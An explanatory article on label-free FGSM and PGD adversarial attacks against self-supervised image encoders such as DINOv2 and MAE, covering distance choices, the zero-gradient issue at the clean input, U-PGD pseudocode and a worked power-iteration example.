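# Label-free FGSM and PGD attacks on representation encoders

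## Encoders and supervised adversarial attacks

Label-free FGSM and PGD attacks make a small change to an input, usually an image, to cause a large change in how a neural network represents it. They target representation encoders, which are trained networks f that map an input x to a vector f(x), its representation. Later models use this vector in place of the original image. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and projected gradient descent (PGD) were introduced in 2014 and 2017 as attacks on classifiers, and in that form they need a class label to push the prediction toward or away from. But developers train many encoders on unlabelled images, without any class labels, and publish them for others to build on. To attack these encoders, the label-free versions change the quantity that the attacker tries to raise or lower, but keep most of the procedure.

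### Encoders and the heads that reuse them

A colour image of 224 × 224 pixels consists of 150,528 numbers, one for each of three colours at each pixel. These numbers, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, form the input x. An encoder turns x into a much shorter vector. The smallest version of DINOv2, an image encoder from Meta, outputs 384 numbers for the image as a whole, and the largest version of its successor, DINOv3, outputs 4,096. A single number in the vector usually has no plain meaning, but the geometry of the vectors matters because a good encoder gives similar vectors to images with similar content.

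Self-supervised training produces an encoder without labels. The developer trains the network on a pretext task, whose right answers come from the data itself. For images, *A Cookbook of Self-Supervised Learning* (Balestriero, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2023) describes tasks in which the network predicts hidden patches of a picture, and others in which it learns to give similar representations to two altered copies of the same picture, such as a crop and a recoloured version. A network could match the copies perfectly by giving every image the same vector, but the representations would then be useless. Methods of this kind therefore add something to prevent this; contrastive losses, for example, also push the representations of different images apart.

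In *DINOv3*, Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025) trained a network of 6.7 billion parameters on images alone. They started with about 17 billion images from public Instagram posts, selected 1.689 billion of them for balanced coverage, and added other images, including the standard ImageNet collection.

To use a representation for a task, a developer adds a head, a model that maps representations to the task's output, such as a class. The simplest head is a linear probe, a linear classifier trained on the representations of a frozen encoder, one whose parameters stay fixed. For a representation z, the probe computes one score per class, Wz + b, and predicts the class with the highest score. Training adjusts only W and b. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (2016) introduced linear probes to study the inner layers of a network, and they are now commonly used to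 evaluate encoders. *A Mixed Diet Makes DINO An Omnivorous Vision Encoder* (2026), for instance, trains a single linear layer for ten passes over the data to sort images into ImageNet's 1,000 classes. *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) first saves the encoder's outputs to disk, then fits a logistic regression to them.

A linear probe on the largest DINOv3 encoder correctly classifies 88.4% of ImageNet's validation images. The probe has about four million weights and the encoder has 6.7 billion, so nearly all the computation for recognition happens in the encoder, which different tasks share.

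Heads can also be large. *Dithering Defense* (2026) covers systems that put classification, segmentation and depth-estimation heads on DINOv2. It also covers PaliGemma, in which the language model Gemma produces text from the output of a frozen image encoder, SigLIP. Image search needs no trained head. Siméoni and colleagues rank the images in a database by how closely their representations point in the same direction as the query's. All these systems pass the image through an encoder first, so a weakness in a shared encoder can affect every system that uses it.

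### Perturbations and the ℓ∞ ball

An adversarial perturbation δ is a small change to an input that someone has chosen in order to make a model go wrong. "Small" needs a definition, and the usual one for FGSM and PGD is the ℓ∞ norm, the largest absolute change to any single input value. The perturbation budget ε sets the limit, ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε. The inputs within reach form the ℓ∞ ball of radius ε around x:

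B(x, ε) = all x̂ with |x̂ᵢ − xᵢ| ≤ ε for every input value i

This "ball" is a cube centred on x, so each value can change by up to ε regardless of how much the others change. An 8-bit image stores each colour value as one of 256 levels, so the common choice ε = 8/255 lets each value shift by up to eight levels. Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, kept most of their experiments to 16 levels or fewer because people see such changes as slight noise, if they notice them at all. The ℓ∞ norm is only a proxy for what people notice. Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy (2025), in *Supplementary Material for Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision*, list alternatives, including the ℓ0 norm, which counts altered pixels, and the ℓ2 norm, which is Euclidean distance.

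FGSM and PGD also require white-box access, meaning that the attacker has the model's architecture and parameters. Anyone who has downloaded a published encoder has this access. With it, the attacker can use backpropagation to compute the gradient of any differentiable function of the model's output with respect to the input. This gradient measures how fast the function rises or falls as each pixel value changes.

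### FGSM: one step along the sign of the gradient

Let h be a classification head, so that h(f(x)) is the classifier's output, and let L be the classification loss. For the usual cross-entropy loss, L is the negative logarithm of the probability that the classifier assigns to a given label. The untargeted attack raises the loss on the true label y:

x̂ = clip(x + α · sign(∇ₓ L(h(f(x)), y)))

The targeted attack lowers the loss on a label t of the attacker's choosing:

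x̂ = clip(x − α · sign(∇ₓ L(h(f(x)), t)))

Here α is the step size, the distance each input value moves. If α = ε, a single step makes the largest change allowed. The sign function replaces positive gradient entries with +1 and negative ones with −1, and leaves zeros unchanged. The clip function sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1, so the result is still a valid image. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) gave the untargeted formula without the clipping.

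FGSM uses only the sign of the gradient because this maximizes a linear approximation of the loss under an ℓ∞ limit. For a small δ, the loss changes by roughly the sum of gᵢδᵢ over all input values, where gᵢ is the gradient's entry for value i. The limit lets each δᵢ lie anywhere between −ε and ε, regardless of the others, so the sum is largest when δᵢ is +ε wherever gᵢ is positive and −ε wherever gᵢ is negative, which is ε · sign(g). A pixel value with a slight influence on the loss therefore moves as far as one with a strong influence.

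Goodfellow and colleagues used the same sum to explain why such small changes do so much damage. In a linear model with n weights of average magnitude m, the sign perturbation shifts the output by εmn, which grows with the number of inputs even though no input changes by more than ε. For a 224 × 224 colour image and ε = 8/255, the shift is about 4,700m. Random noise that adds or subtracts ε at each input mostly cancels out, and its typical effect is only about 12m if the weights are similar in magnitude.

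FGSM is exact for logistic regression, meaning that no other perturbation within the budget increases the loss more. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to tell handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6%, and FGSM at ε = 0.25 raised the error to 99%. This budget is large, but the digits are almost pure black and white and remain legible under it.

The targeted form exists because untargeted attacks often produce uninteresting mistakes. ImageNet has many near-identical classes, and Kurakin and colleagues observed that raising the loss on the true label may only make the model mistake one breed of sled dog for another. They instead targeted the class that the model rated least likely, which produces errors such as labelling a dog as an aeroplane.

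### PGD: many small steps inside the ball

The approximation behind FGSM holds close to x. In a deep network the gradient can change direction well before the perturbation reaches the edge of the ball, and a single full-size step takes no account of this. The remedy is to take small steps and recompute the gradient after each. PGD starts from a random point u steps away, where each entry of u comes from a uniform distribution between −ε and ε, and then repeats one update:

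x̂₀ = clip(x + u)

x̂ₖ₊₁ = clip(Π(x̂ₖ + α · sign(∇L(h(f(x̂ₖ)), y)))), with the gradient taken with respect to x̂ₖ

As with FGSM, the targeted version subtracts the step and replaces y with t.

The projection Π returns the point of the ball nearest to its argument. For an ℓ∞ ball, it acts on each value separately: Π(z)ᵢ = min(xᵢ + ε, max(xᵢ − ε, zᵢ)). Suppose ε = 0.03 and a pixel value starts at 0.50. If the attack has moved it to 0.525 and the next step adds 0.01, the projection reduces the result from 0.535 to 0.53, the largest value the ball allows. A pixel value that starts at 0.98 could rise to 1.01 without leaving the ball, so the clipping is needed to keep it from exceeding 1.

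Kurakin and colleagues had already iterated FGSM in this way, with steps of one level out of 255, but they started from x itself. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, started from random points, so an attacker can run the procedure several times on one image and keep the result with the highest loss. To find out how much a single run is likely to miss, they ran PGD from 100,000 random starts around each of several images. The runs reached many different local maxima, far apart in the ball, but the loss at these maxima was nearly the same. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better. The results are evidence for this on the networks they tried, but they don't prove it, since a rare point with much higher loss could still exist.

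How much PGD's extra steps gain over FGSM depends on the model. They may add little against a network with ordinary training, since FGSM alone cut the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' handwritten-digit classifier from 99.2% to 6.4%. They matter more against networks that have gone through adversarial training, in which the network trains on attacked inputs generated along the way. Mądry and colleagues' adversarially trained classifier for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, scored 87.3% on clean images and 56.1% under FGSM at a budget of eight levels. Seven steps of PGD reduced its accuracy to 50.0%, and twenty steps to 45.8%. The adversarially trained digit classifier kept 95.6% accuracy under FGSM but 89.3% under PGD with 100 steps and 20 restarts. Testing these models with FGSM alone would have made them seem safer than they were. Mądry and colleagues also found that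 networks trained against FGSM at large budgets had no resistance to PGD.

On ImageNet, *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale* (2016) reports error rates of about 63% to 69% under FGSM, for budgets from 2 to 32 levels, and over 99% for iterated steps towards the least likely class. Not all of the difference comes from iterating, because the first attack is untargeted and the second is targeted. Kurakin and colleagues found that untargeted iteration beat FGSM at budgets below 48 levels but stopped improving above that, while FGSM reduced accuracy almost to zero at 128. At that budget, the noise also made the image unrecognisable to people. PGD is the stronger attack when the budget is small enough for the change to go unnoticed, but it takes more computation. Running 100 steps with 20 restarts requires 2,000 gradients, while FGSM requires one.

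### A public encoder and a private head

Every formula above contains a head h and a label, y or t, but an encoder on its own supplies neither. It returns a vector, such as DINOv3's 4,096 numbers, that contains no class probabilities, so the cross-entropy loss cannot be computed.

In *Robustness of Unsupervised Representation Learning without Labels*, Petrov and Kwiatkowska (2022) describe an attacker who has white-box access to an encoder, for example an open-source one, but no access to the model that somebody else has built on top of it. The attacker may not know which classes that model distinguishes, or even whether it is a classifier. In *Task-Agnostic Attacks Against Vision Foundation Models*, Pulfer, Belousov and colleagues (2025) add that knowing one task head is of limited use, since a perturbation built from one task's loss may not affect another task.

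Later work adopts a similar threat model, though the assumptions vary. *VEAttack* (2025) attacks the image encoder inside large vision-language models, *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) explicitly requires the attack to be independent of the downstream task, and *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* (2026) seeks a defense against such attacks. In *SW-ProxyCE* (2026), which concerns encoders for brain-wave (EEG) recordings, the attacker cannot query the private model and does not need its head, but still depends on a small labelled set of recordings for the same task.

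White-box access to the public encoder is most useful when the private system uses the encoder unchanged. If the owner of the head has fine-tuned the encoder, the attacker computes gradients through a different network from the one in use, and the perturbation may not transfer.

Petrov and Kwiatkowska keep the sign step, the projection and the clipping, but replace the classification loss with a divergence d, a non-negative measure of difference between two representations that is zero only when they are equal. An untargeted attack pushes the representation of the altered image away from that of the original, and a targeted attack pulls it towards the representation of some other image. Computing d requires only the encoder's outputs, so the attacker needs neither a label nor a head. In one of their examples, the attack gives pictures of cats representations close to those of dogs, and a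 linear probe not used in the attack classifies them as dogs. If two images have identical representations, a head that uses only representations cannot tell them apart, whatever its task. Attackers will rarely achieve an exact match, however, and how close a match is depends on the divergence they use to measure it.

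## Choosing a distance between representations

Petrov and Kwiatkowska require only that the divergence d is never negative and that d(r, r′) = 0 exactly when the representations r and r′ are equal. A metric must also be symmetric, so that d(r, r′) = d(r′, r), and obey the triangle inequality, so that a detour through a third point is never shorter than the direct route. The attack doesn't rely on either property, because one of the two representations (the clean one or the target's) stays fixed, so the attacker can keep the same argument order throughout, and the procedure never adds distances along a route.

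The triangle inequality matters little here. Squared Euclidean distance violates it, and so is not a metric: on a line, the squared distance from 0 to 2 is 4, but the squared distances from 0 to 1 and from 1 to 2 add up to only 2. Yet squaring the distance changes no step of FGSM or PGD, because both use only the signs of the gradient, and the gradient of d², 2d · ∇d, has the same signs as ∇d wherever d is above zero. In practice, FGSM and PGD do require the attacker to be able to differentiate d.

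*Revealing Hidden Vulnerabilities in Autoencoders through Gradient Signal Restoration* (2025) lists Euclidean distance, Wasserstein distance and cosine similarity among the objectives of untargeted attacks on autoencoders, encoders trained together with a decoder that reconstructs the input.

### Euclidean and cosine distance

Euclidean distance is the length of the difference between the two vectors:

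d(r, r′) = ‖r − r′‖₂ = √(Σⱼ (rⱼ − r′ⱼ)²)

It meets both conditions and responds to a change in any coordinate. *Training-Free Reconstruction-Based AI-Generated Image Detectors Are Inherently Vulnerable to Adversarial Examples* (2026) uses it against detectors that classify an image as real or AI-generated based on how well an autoencoder reconstructs it. Pushing the encoder's output as far as possible from its original value makes the image harder to reconstruct.

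Euclidean distance depends on the scale of the representations. If a developer multiplied every representation by 10 and divided the head's weights on them by 10, every prediction would stay the same, but every distance would be ten times as large. A distance of 5 can therefore only be interpreted relative to how far apart the encoder usually places two images. Nguyen, Lim and Torr (2022) point out in *Task-Agnostic Robust Representation Learning* that this is a problem for defenders too. Training an encoder to keep the distance small may only shrink all its outputs, which larger weights in the next layer can easily undo. Scale also matters within a single vector, because coordinates with a wide range dominate the distance even if the head gives them little weight.

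Cosine distance compares only directions:

d(r, r′) = 1 − (r · r′) / (‖r‖₂ ‖r′‖₂)

The fraction is the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular ones and −1 for opposite ones. Cosine distance is unaffected by the overall scale of the representations, but it misses any change in length. For example, the vectors r and 2r differ but have a cosine distance of zero, so the second condition fails unless the encoder normalises its outputs, dividing each by its length. For vectors of length 1, the squared Euclidean distance is exactly twice the cosine distance, and the two lead to the same attack steps.

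Without normalisation, they can disagree about which of two changes is larger. Take the clean representation (1, 0) and two attacked versions of it:

| Attacked representation | Euclidean distance | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 0) | 2 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1.41 | 1 |

Suppose the clean vector is (1, 0) and an attacker can move it to either (3, 0) or (0, 1). An attacker using Euclidean distance would choose (3, 0), and one using cosine distance would choose (0, 1), but which of them changes the prediction depends on the head. A linear probe that uses the first coordinate as its score for "cat" and the second as its score for "dog" predicts "cat" for the clean vector and for (3, 0), but "dog" for (0, 1). Now suppose another probe has the same "cat" score, but its "dog" score is twice the first coordinate minus 1.5. It also predicts "cat" for the clean vector, with scores of 1 for "cat"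 and 0.5 for "dog". Moving to (3, 0) changes the prediction to "dog", with scores of 3 and 4.5, while moving to (0, 1) does not. Lengthening the vector changes this probe's prediction only because of the constant term. In a linear probe without constant terms, it would multiply all scores by the same factor and leave the highest-scoring class unchanged.

### Mean-centring

Cosine similarity also has a problem when the representations of all images share a large common component. Suppose an encoder outputs two numbers, the first always 10 and the second between −1 and 1, depending on the image. An attack that changes (10, 1) to (10, −1) reverses everything specific to the image, but the cosine similarity between the two vectors is still 99/101, or about 0.98. No attack that leaves the first number at 10 can make the similarity lower.

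The remedy is to subtract the average representation μ before comparing:

similarity = cos(f(x̂) − μ, f(x) − μ)

In the example, μ is (10, 0) if the second number averages zero. Subtracting μ gives (0, 1) and (0, −1), which have a similarity of −1. Pulfer and colleagues estimate μ from a sample of training images, without labels, and use PGD to minimise the centred similarity. They found that the average representation is far from the origin in several encoders, including versions of DINO, the predecessor of DINOv2. Euclidean distance does not need centring because μ cancels when one vector is subtracted from the other.

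Centring changes the reported similarity far more than it changes the attack. Pulfer and colleagues ran their attack with and without centring on four encoders and measured the accuracy of a classifier on ten ImageNet classes. For MAE, an encoder trained to fill in hidden patches of images, centring lowered accuracy under attack from 9.2% to 6.2%. For the other three, it improved the attack by half a percentage point or less. This may be because, when the common component is large, raw cosine distance is roughly proportional to the squared Euclidean distance between the remaining parts, so an attack that maximises it still moves the representation in a useful direction. In the example above, the squared distance is 4, and dividing by 2 × 10² gives 0.02, which matches the cosine distance.

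Petrov and Kwiatkowska's measurements on MAE show that raw cosine similarity can be misleading. After ten steps of an untargeted attack with ε = 0.10, the median Euclidean distance between an image's original and attacked representations was greater than the distance between the representations of 99.9% of pairs of different images, yet the median raw cosine similarity was still 0.94. After 50 steps, it had fallen to −0.23. The common component can therefore keep raw cosine similarity high early in an attack, but a strong enough attack can change that component too.

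### Checking one distance against another

An encoder can look robust simply because its developer trained it against attacks that use the same distance as the evaluation. Petrov and Kwiatkowska further trained MOCOv2, whose contrastive training relies on cosine similarity, on attacked images. They trained one version on untargeted Euclidean attacks and another on targeted ones. A comparison in Euclidean distance might favour these versions over the original, so they also reported the cosine similarity between clean and attacked representations.

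Ten steps of an untargeted attack with ε = 0.05 reduced the median similarity to 0.31 for the original encoder, but it stayed at 0.95 for the version trained on untargeted attacks and 0.93 for the version trained on targeted attacks. When the attack instead pulled images towards the representations of other images, the similarity to the target was only 0.29 after five steps in both adversarially trained versions. The representations of different images therefore do not all point in the same direction, so a shared component probably does not explain the similarities of 0.95 and 0.93.

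The improvement therefore carries over from Euclidean distance to cosine similarity, but the test was limited because the attacks still maximised Euclidean distance, and cosine similarity was used only to score the results. An attack that minimised cosine similarity directly might do more damage. The benefit also shrank as attacks grew stronger. At 50 steps, the similarities were 0.15 for the original encoder and 0.59 and 0.52 for the two retrained versions. For MOCOv3, a later encoder with a transformer architecture, the same kinds of training raised the similarity at ten steps from 0.12 to 0.56 and 0.47, but at 50 steps all three versions had similarities between 0.05 and 0.12.

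### Encoders that output a distribution

A variational autoencoder (VAE) is an autoencoder whose encoder outputs a probability distribution instead of a single vector. The distribution is usually a Gaussian with mean μⱼ and standard deviation σⱼ for each coordinate j. The decoder reconstructs the image from a vector drawn from this distribution. In an attack on such an encoder, d has to compare two distributions, P and Q.

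The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is the average of ln(p(z)/q(z)) over vectors z drawn from P, where p and q are the two densities. For Gaussians with independent coordinates it becomes:

KL(P ‖ Q) = ½ Σⱼ [ (μⱼᴾ − μⱼ^Q)² / (σⱼ^Q)² + (σⱼᴾ/σⱼ^Q)² − 1 − 2 ln(σⱼᴾ/σⱼ^Q) ]

The first term measures the shift in the mean relative to the spread, and the others measure the change in spread. If the mean of one coordinate moves by 1 and the standard deviation stays at 1, the divergence is 0.5. With a standard deviation of 0.1, the same shift gives 50, because the two distributions barely overlap. Multiplying all means and standard deviations by 10 doesn't change the divergence, so shrinking the representations no longer makes an encoder look more robust. This is why Nguyen and colleagues chose the KL divergence.

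They also proved a link to the loss of any head. Let K be the largest KL divergence that an attack can cause, averaged over images, and let M be an upper limit on the head's loss. Then:

loss under attack ≤ loss on clean images + (M/√2) · √K

With M = 3 and K = 0.02, an attack can add at most 0.3 to the loss. But once K reaches 2, the second term equals M, and the bound becomes a limit the loss could never exceed anyway. A shift of 0.2 in a single coordinate with a standard deviation of 0.1 is enough for a divergence of 2. The guarantee is therefore useful only for encoders that are already very stable.

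KL divergence is not symmetric. If P and Q are normal distributions with the same mean and standard deviations of 1 and 2, KL(P ‖ Q) is about 0.32 and KL(Q ‖ P) is about 0.81. Nguyen and colleagues put the clean distribution first. The targeted attack in *Certifiably Robust Variational Autoencoders* (2021) puts the attacked distribution first and the target distribution second, and adds a penalty on the size of the perturbation.

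Wasserstein distance measures the cheapest way to move the probability mass of one distribution so that it forms the other. If moving a unit of mass costs the squared distance it travels, the result for Gaussians with independent coordinates is simple:

W₂²(P, Q) = Σⱼ [ (μⱼᴾ − μⱼ^Q)² + (σⱼᴾ − σⱼ^Q)² ]

With Wasserstein distance, a shift of 1 in one mean counts as 1 regardless of the standard deviations. Unlike KL divergence, it therefore doesn't measure whether the distributions still overlap, and it depends on scale just as Euclidean distance does. However, it remains finite when the standard deviations shrink to zero, whereas the KL divergence between two different points is infinite. An ordinary encoder, which outputs one vector, is this limiting case, and the Wasserstein distance is then the distance between the two vectors.

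In *Adversarially Robust Representations with Smooth Encoders*, Cemgil, Ghaisas and colleagues (2020) used this distance to attack VAEs. For an image x, they used PGD to look for the perturbation δ within the budget that maximises the Wasserstein distance between the encoder's distributions for x and x + δ. They expected large distances because the standard VAE training objective evaluates the encoder only at the training images, so it places no direct constraint on the output anywhere else. In a small VAE with discrete inputs, they showed that the encoder kept its random initial settings for inputs missing from the training data. They then trained the encoder to give each perturbed image the attack finds nearly the same distribution as the original image. They tried between 1 and 50 PGD steps and budgets from 0.01 to 0.3.

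If the standard deviations are the same for every input, this attack reduces to maximising the squared Euclidean distance between means. Otherwise, changes in spread can contribute to the distance. The linear classifiers that Cemgil and colleagues placed on the encoder used only the means, so a change in spread alone could not affect them. KL attacks on such a system can also increase the distance without affecting the classifier. To avoid depending on one distance, *Improving VAEs' Robustness to Adversarial Attack* (2019) and *Robust VAEs via Generating Process of Noise Augmented Data* (2024) test models under both.

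Clean and attacked representations have to be compared image by image. *How to Enhance Downstream Adversarial Robustness (almost) without Touching the Pre-Trained Foundation Model?* (2025) shows that the Wasserstein distance between the clean and attacked sets is only a lower bound on the average distance that individual representations move. If an attack swapped the representations of a cat image and a dog image, the set would not change and the Wasserstein distance would be zero, even though both images would be misclassified.

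### Where in the network to measure

The attacker also decides which of the network's outputs to compare. The obvious choice is the encoder's final vector, which downstream heads receive. Many self-supervised methods also add a small network after the encoder, called a projection head or predictor, and compute the training loss on its output. Developers usually discard this network after training. When Petrov and Kwiatkowska generated targeted attacks to train MOCOv3, they took the target representation after the predictor. A distance measured there can miss important changes, because the added network may map two different representations to the same output even when a downstream head attached before it can produce different outputs for them.

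A vision transformer gives the attacker more vectors to choose from. It cuts the image into patches and keeps one vector for each, called a patch token, along with a class token that summarises the whole image. Each layer updates all these tokens. The attacker can target the class token, the patch tokens or a combination, and the choice affects which downstream tasks the attack harms most.

The choice of layer also affects how well the attack works. Pulfer and colleagues attacked the class token at each of the 12 layers of the smallest DINOv2 encoder, keeping the average distortion at about 2.5 levels out of 255. A classifier on the final layer's output scored 96.3% on clean photographs. Attacking the third layer reduced this to 27.1%, but attacking the sixth left it at 91.1%. Attacks on the last two layers were the most effective, reducing accuracy to 6.2% for the eleventh and 7.5% for the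 twelfth. It makes sense that attacks near the end work well, since the heads use the final layer's tokens, but Pulfer and colleagues have no explanation for why attacks on the middle layers are weaker.

The same experiment shows that moving a representation farther does not always hurt the classifier more. The attack on the twelfth layer lowered the cosine similarity between the clean and attacked final class tokens to −0.8, while the attack on the eleventh lowered it only to about 0. Yet the classifier did slightly worse under the attack on the eleventh layer.

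## Untargeted attacks that push a representation away from its original value

In an untargeted label-free attack, the attacker tries to solve this problem:

maximise d(f(x + δ), f(x)) over all δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Untargeted label-free attacks use the clean representation f(x) where a supervised attack would use the true label. Petrov and Kwiatkowska call the one-step version U-FGSM and the multi-step version U-PGD. Supervised FGSM takes its gradient at the clean input, but the divergence from f(x) gives no attack direction at that point.

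### Why the attack cannot start at the clean input

At δ = 0 the two representations are equal, so d is zero. Since d can never be negative, the attack starts at the minimum of the function it is meant to increase. A smooth function has zero gradient at its minimum, so the sign step leaves the input unchanged. PGD from the same point would compute the same zero gradient at every step and return the clean image. Someone who tested an encoder this way would measure zero divergence and could mistake a failed attack for a perfectly robust encoder.

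The gradient of the squared Euclidean distance shows where the zero comes from. Let J(x) be the Jacobian of the encoder at x, the matrix whose entry in row j and column i is the rate at which coordinate j of the representation changes with input value i. Then, with the gradient taken with respect to δ:

∇ ‖f(x + δ) − f(x)‖² = 2 J(x + δ)ᵀ (f(x + δ) − f(x))

At δ = 0, the difference f(x + δ) − f(x) is the zero vector, so the product is zero however sensitive the encoder is. Cosine distance has the same problem, with or without mean-centring, because cosine similarity is at its maximum of 1 when the two vectors are equal. The KL divergence also has this problem.

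The unsquared Euclidean distance has no gradient at this point. In one dimension it is |t|, whose slope is −1 to the left of zero and +1 to the right. PyTorch still returns a value, but the attacker can't use it. The built-in norm gives a gradient of zero, while a hand-written square root of a sum of squares gives "not a number" because it multiplies zero by infinity.

Supervised FGSM rarely has this problem. If a classifier gives the true class a probability of 90%, the cross-entropy loss is about 0.105, which is above its minimum of zero, so the gradient at the clean input is usually nonzero. A targeted label-free attack can also start at x, because the distance from there to another image's representation is normally well above zero.

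### U-FGSM and U-PGD step by step

The remedy is to take the first gradient a little way off the clean input. For U-FGSM, Petrov and Kwiatkowska add a small offset η:

```
Untargeted U-FGSM
Given: encoder f, input x, divergence d, step size α, small offset η

1. r ← f(x), and treat r as a constant from here on
2. g ← gradient of d(f(z), r) with respect to z, at z = x + η
3. return clip(x + α · sign(g))
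```

The offset determines only the direction of the step. The step starts at x, so the result stays inside the ball whenever α is no larger than ε.

U-PGD uses the random start of ordinary PGD, which already lies away from x:

```
Untargeted U-PGD
Given: encoder f, input x, divergence d, budget ε, step size α, steps K

1. r ← f(x), and treat r as a constant from here on
2. draw each entry of u uniformly between −ε and ε
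3. z ← clip(x + u)
4. repeat K times:
       g ← gradient of d(f(z), r) with respect to z
       z ← clip(Π(z + α · sign(g)))
5. return z
```

The random start is an optional improvement in supervised PGD, but here the attacker needs it or a substitute. Petrov and Kwiatkowska note that the attacker can still start at x, as Kurakin and colleagues did, by adding η in the first iteration only.

Both attacks take about as much computation as their supervised versions, plus one pass through the encoder to compute f(x). As in supervised PGD, the attacker can try several random starts and keep the best result, here the one with the largest divergence, which can be computed without a label.

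### The first step as power iteration

For a small perturbation, the encoder is approximately linear, so f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + Jδ, where J is the Jacobian at x. The squared Euclidean divergence is then approximately

‖Jδ‖² = δᵀJᵀJδ

and its gradient with respect to δ is 2JᵀJδ. At δ = η, the factor of 2 doesn't affect the signs, so U-FGSM moves along

sign(JᵀJη)

The matrix JᵀJ has one row and one column for every input value. Its eigenvectors are the directions it stretches without turning, and its eigenvalues are the stretching factors. A perturbation of length ℓ along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ causes a squared divergence of about λℓ², so each eigenvalue also measures how vulnerable the encoder is in that direction.

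A random offset is a mixture of all the eigenvectors of JᵀJ. Multiplying the offset by JᵀJ scales each component by its eigenvalue, so the directions that the encoder is most sensitive to grow relative to the rest. With repeated multiplication, the eigenvector with the largest eigenvalue dominates. This procedure is power iteration, a standard way to find a matrix's leading eigenvector. It fails only if the starting offset is exactly perpendicular to that eigenvector.

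U-PGD follows a sign version of power iteration. Ordinary power iteration rescales each result to a fixed length, which suits a limit on the perturbation's Euclidean length. U-PGD limits the perturbation's ℓ∞ norm instead and, like FGSM, keeps only the sign of each entry. The perturbation therefore tends towards a corner of the ℓ∞ ball, where every value has changed by the full ε, rather than towards the eigenvector.

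Most of a random perturbation η has no effect on the representation to first order. The smallest DINOv2 encoder reduces 150,528 input values to 384 outputs, so at least 150,144 independent input directions have no first-order effect. Multiplying η by JᵀJ removes its components along these directions, although taking the sign of the result reintroduces some of them. The attacker doesn't need to build JᵀJ, which would have about 22.7 billion entries, because a single backpropagation pass at x + η gives approximately 2JᵀJη.

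As long as the linear approximation holds, only the direction of η affects the step, because doubling η doubles the gradient without changing its signs. Reversing η changes the step from δ to −δ, but both cause the same squared divergence in this approximation.

The other divergences lead to similar expressions. In the table, p = Jδ is the approximate change in the representation, or in the means for an encoder that outputs a distribution:

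| Divergence | Gradient at the clean input | Approximate value for small δ |
|---|---|---|
| Squared Euclidean | zero | ‖p‖² |
| Euclidean | none | ‖p‖ |
| Cosine | zero | ‖p⊥‖² / (2‖f(x)‖²), where p⊥ is the part of p perpendicular to f(x) |
| KL, Gaussian with fixed standard deviations | zero | ½ Σⱼ (pⱼ/σⱼ)² |

For cosine distance and KL divergence, the first step is again the sign of a matrix times η, where the matrix is JᵀWJ and W is a weighting matrix.

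In a deep network, the Jacobian J changes as the attack moves away from x. The gradient at a later point z is 2J(z)ᵀ(f(z) − f(x)), which depends on both the encoder's sensitivity at z and the representation's displacement so far. U-PGD therefore tends to push the representation further in the direction it has already moved, and the random start can influence where the attack ends up.

### A worked example with two inputs

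Take the encoder f(x) = Wx with two inputs and two outputs:

W = [[3, 1], [0, 1]]

The first output is three times the first input plus the second input, and the second output equals the second input. For a linear encoder, J is W everywhere and the approximation is exact. The matrix that governs the attack is

WᵀW = [[9, 3], [3, 2]]

Let ε = α = 0.1 and let both input values lie between 0.1 and 0.9, so that clipping has no effect. The offset is η = (0.01, −0.02). Multiplying it by WᵀW gives (0.03, −0.01), whose signs are (+, −). U-FGSM therefore returns δ = (0.1, −0.1). The representation moves by Wδ = (0.2, −0.1), so the squared divergence is 0.04 + 0.01 = 0.05.

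This isn't the best possible result. At (0.1, −0.1), WᵀWδ is (0.6, 0.1), so both signs are now positive. A further step gives (0.2, 0), which the projection reduces to (0.1, 0). One more step reaches (0.1, 0.1):

| Point | δ | Change in representation | Squared divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offset | (0.01, −0.02) | (0.01, −0.02) | 0.0005 |
| After step 1 | (0.1, −0.1) | (0.2, −0.1) | 0.05 |
| After step 2 | (0.1, 0) | (0.3, 0) | 0.09 |
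| After step 3 | (0.1, 0.1) | (0.4, 0.1) | 0.17 |

The value 0.17 is the maximum. The squared divergence of a linear encoder is convex, meaning that it curves upwards or is flat in every direction, so it reaches its maximum over a square at a corner. The corners (0.1, 0.1) and (−0.1, −0.1) give 0.17, and the other two give 0.05.

Ordinary power iteration follows a similar path from the same offset η. Its direction is (0.95, −0.32) after one multiplication and (0.96, 0.28) after two, and it settles at about (0.94, 0.35). The second entry again has the wrong sign at first, because η happened to point mostly along the direction that W stretches least.

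If η is uniformly random in a small square around zero, U-FGSM ends in one of the two weak corners with probability 1/12 and finds the maximum otherwise. With thousands of input dimensions, there are far more ways to get some of the signs wrong, which is one reason to take further steps.

For a linear encoder, no U-PGD step can lower the squared divergence. The squared divergence is convex, and each step either moves an input value in the direction of its gradient entry or leaves it unchanged. The attack can still stop short of the maximum. With W = [[3, 0], [1, 2]] and everything else unchanged, the first step from the same offset again gives (0.1, −0.1), now with a squared divergence of 0.10. The gradient there still has the signs (+, −), so the projection returns every further step to the same corner. The corner (0.1, 0.1) gives 0.18, and the attack would have reached it from η = (0.01,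 0.02), so another random start can help here even though more steps don't.

### Virtual adversarial training

The zero gradient had come up several years earlier in *Distributional Smoothing with Virtual Adversarial Training* (Miyato, Maeda and colleagues, 2015), which dealt with training classifiers with few labels. The method trains a classifier to give similar predictions for an image and slightly altered versions of it, whether or not the image has a label. It replaces the true label in adversarial training with the classifier's own prediction and looks for the perturbation r that changes this prediction most, as measured by the KL divergence. Unlike the loss against a true label, which is usually above zero at the clean input, this divergence is at its minimum of zero there, so its gradient is also zero.

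They therefore approximated the divergence by ½ rᵀHr, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives at r = 0. Under a limit on Euclidean length, the best r points along the leading eigenvector of H. Computing that eigenvector directly takes time proportional to the cube of the number of inputs, so they used power iteration:

1. Draw a random direction v of length 1.
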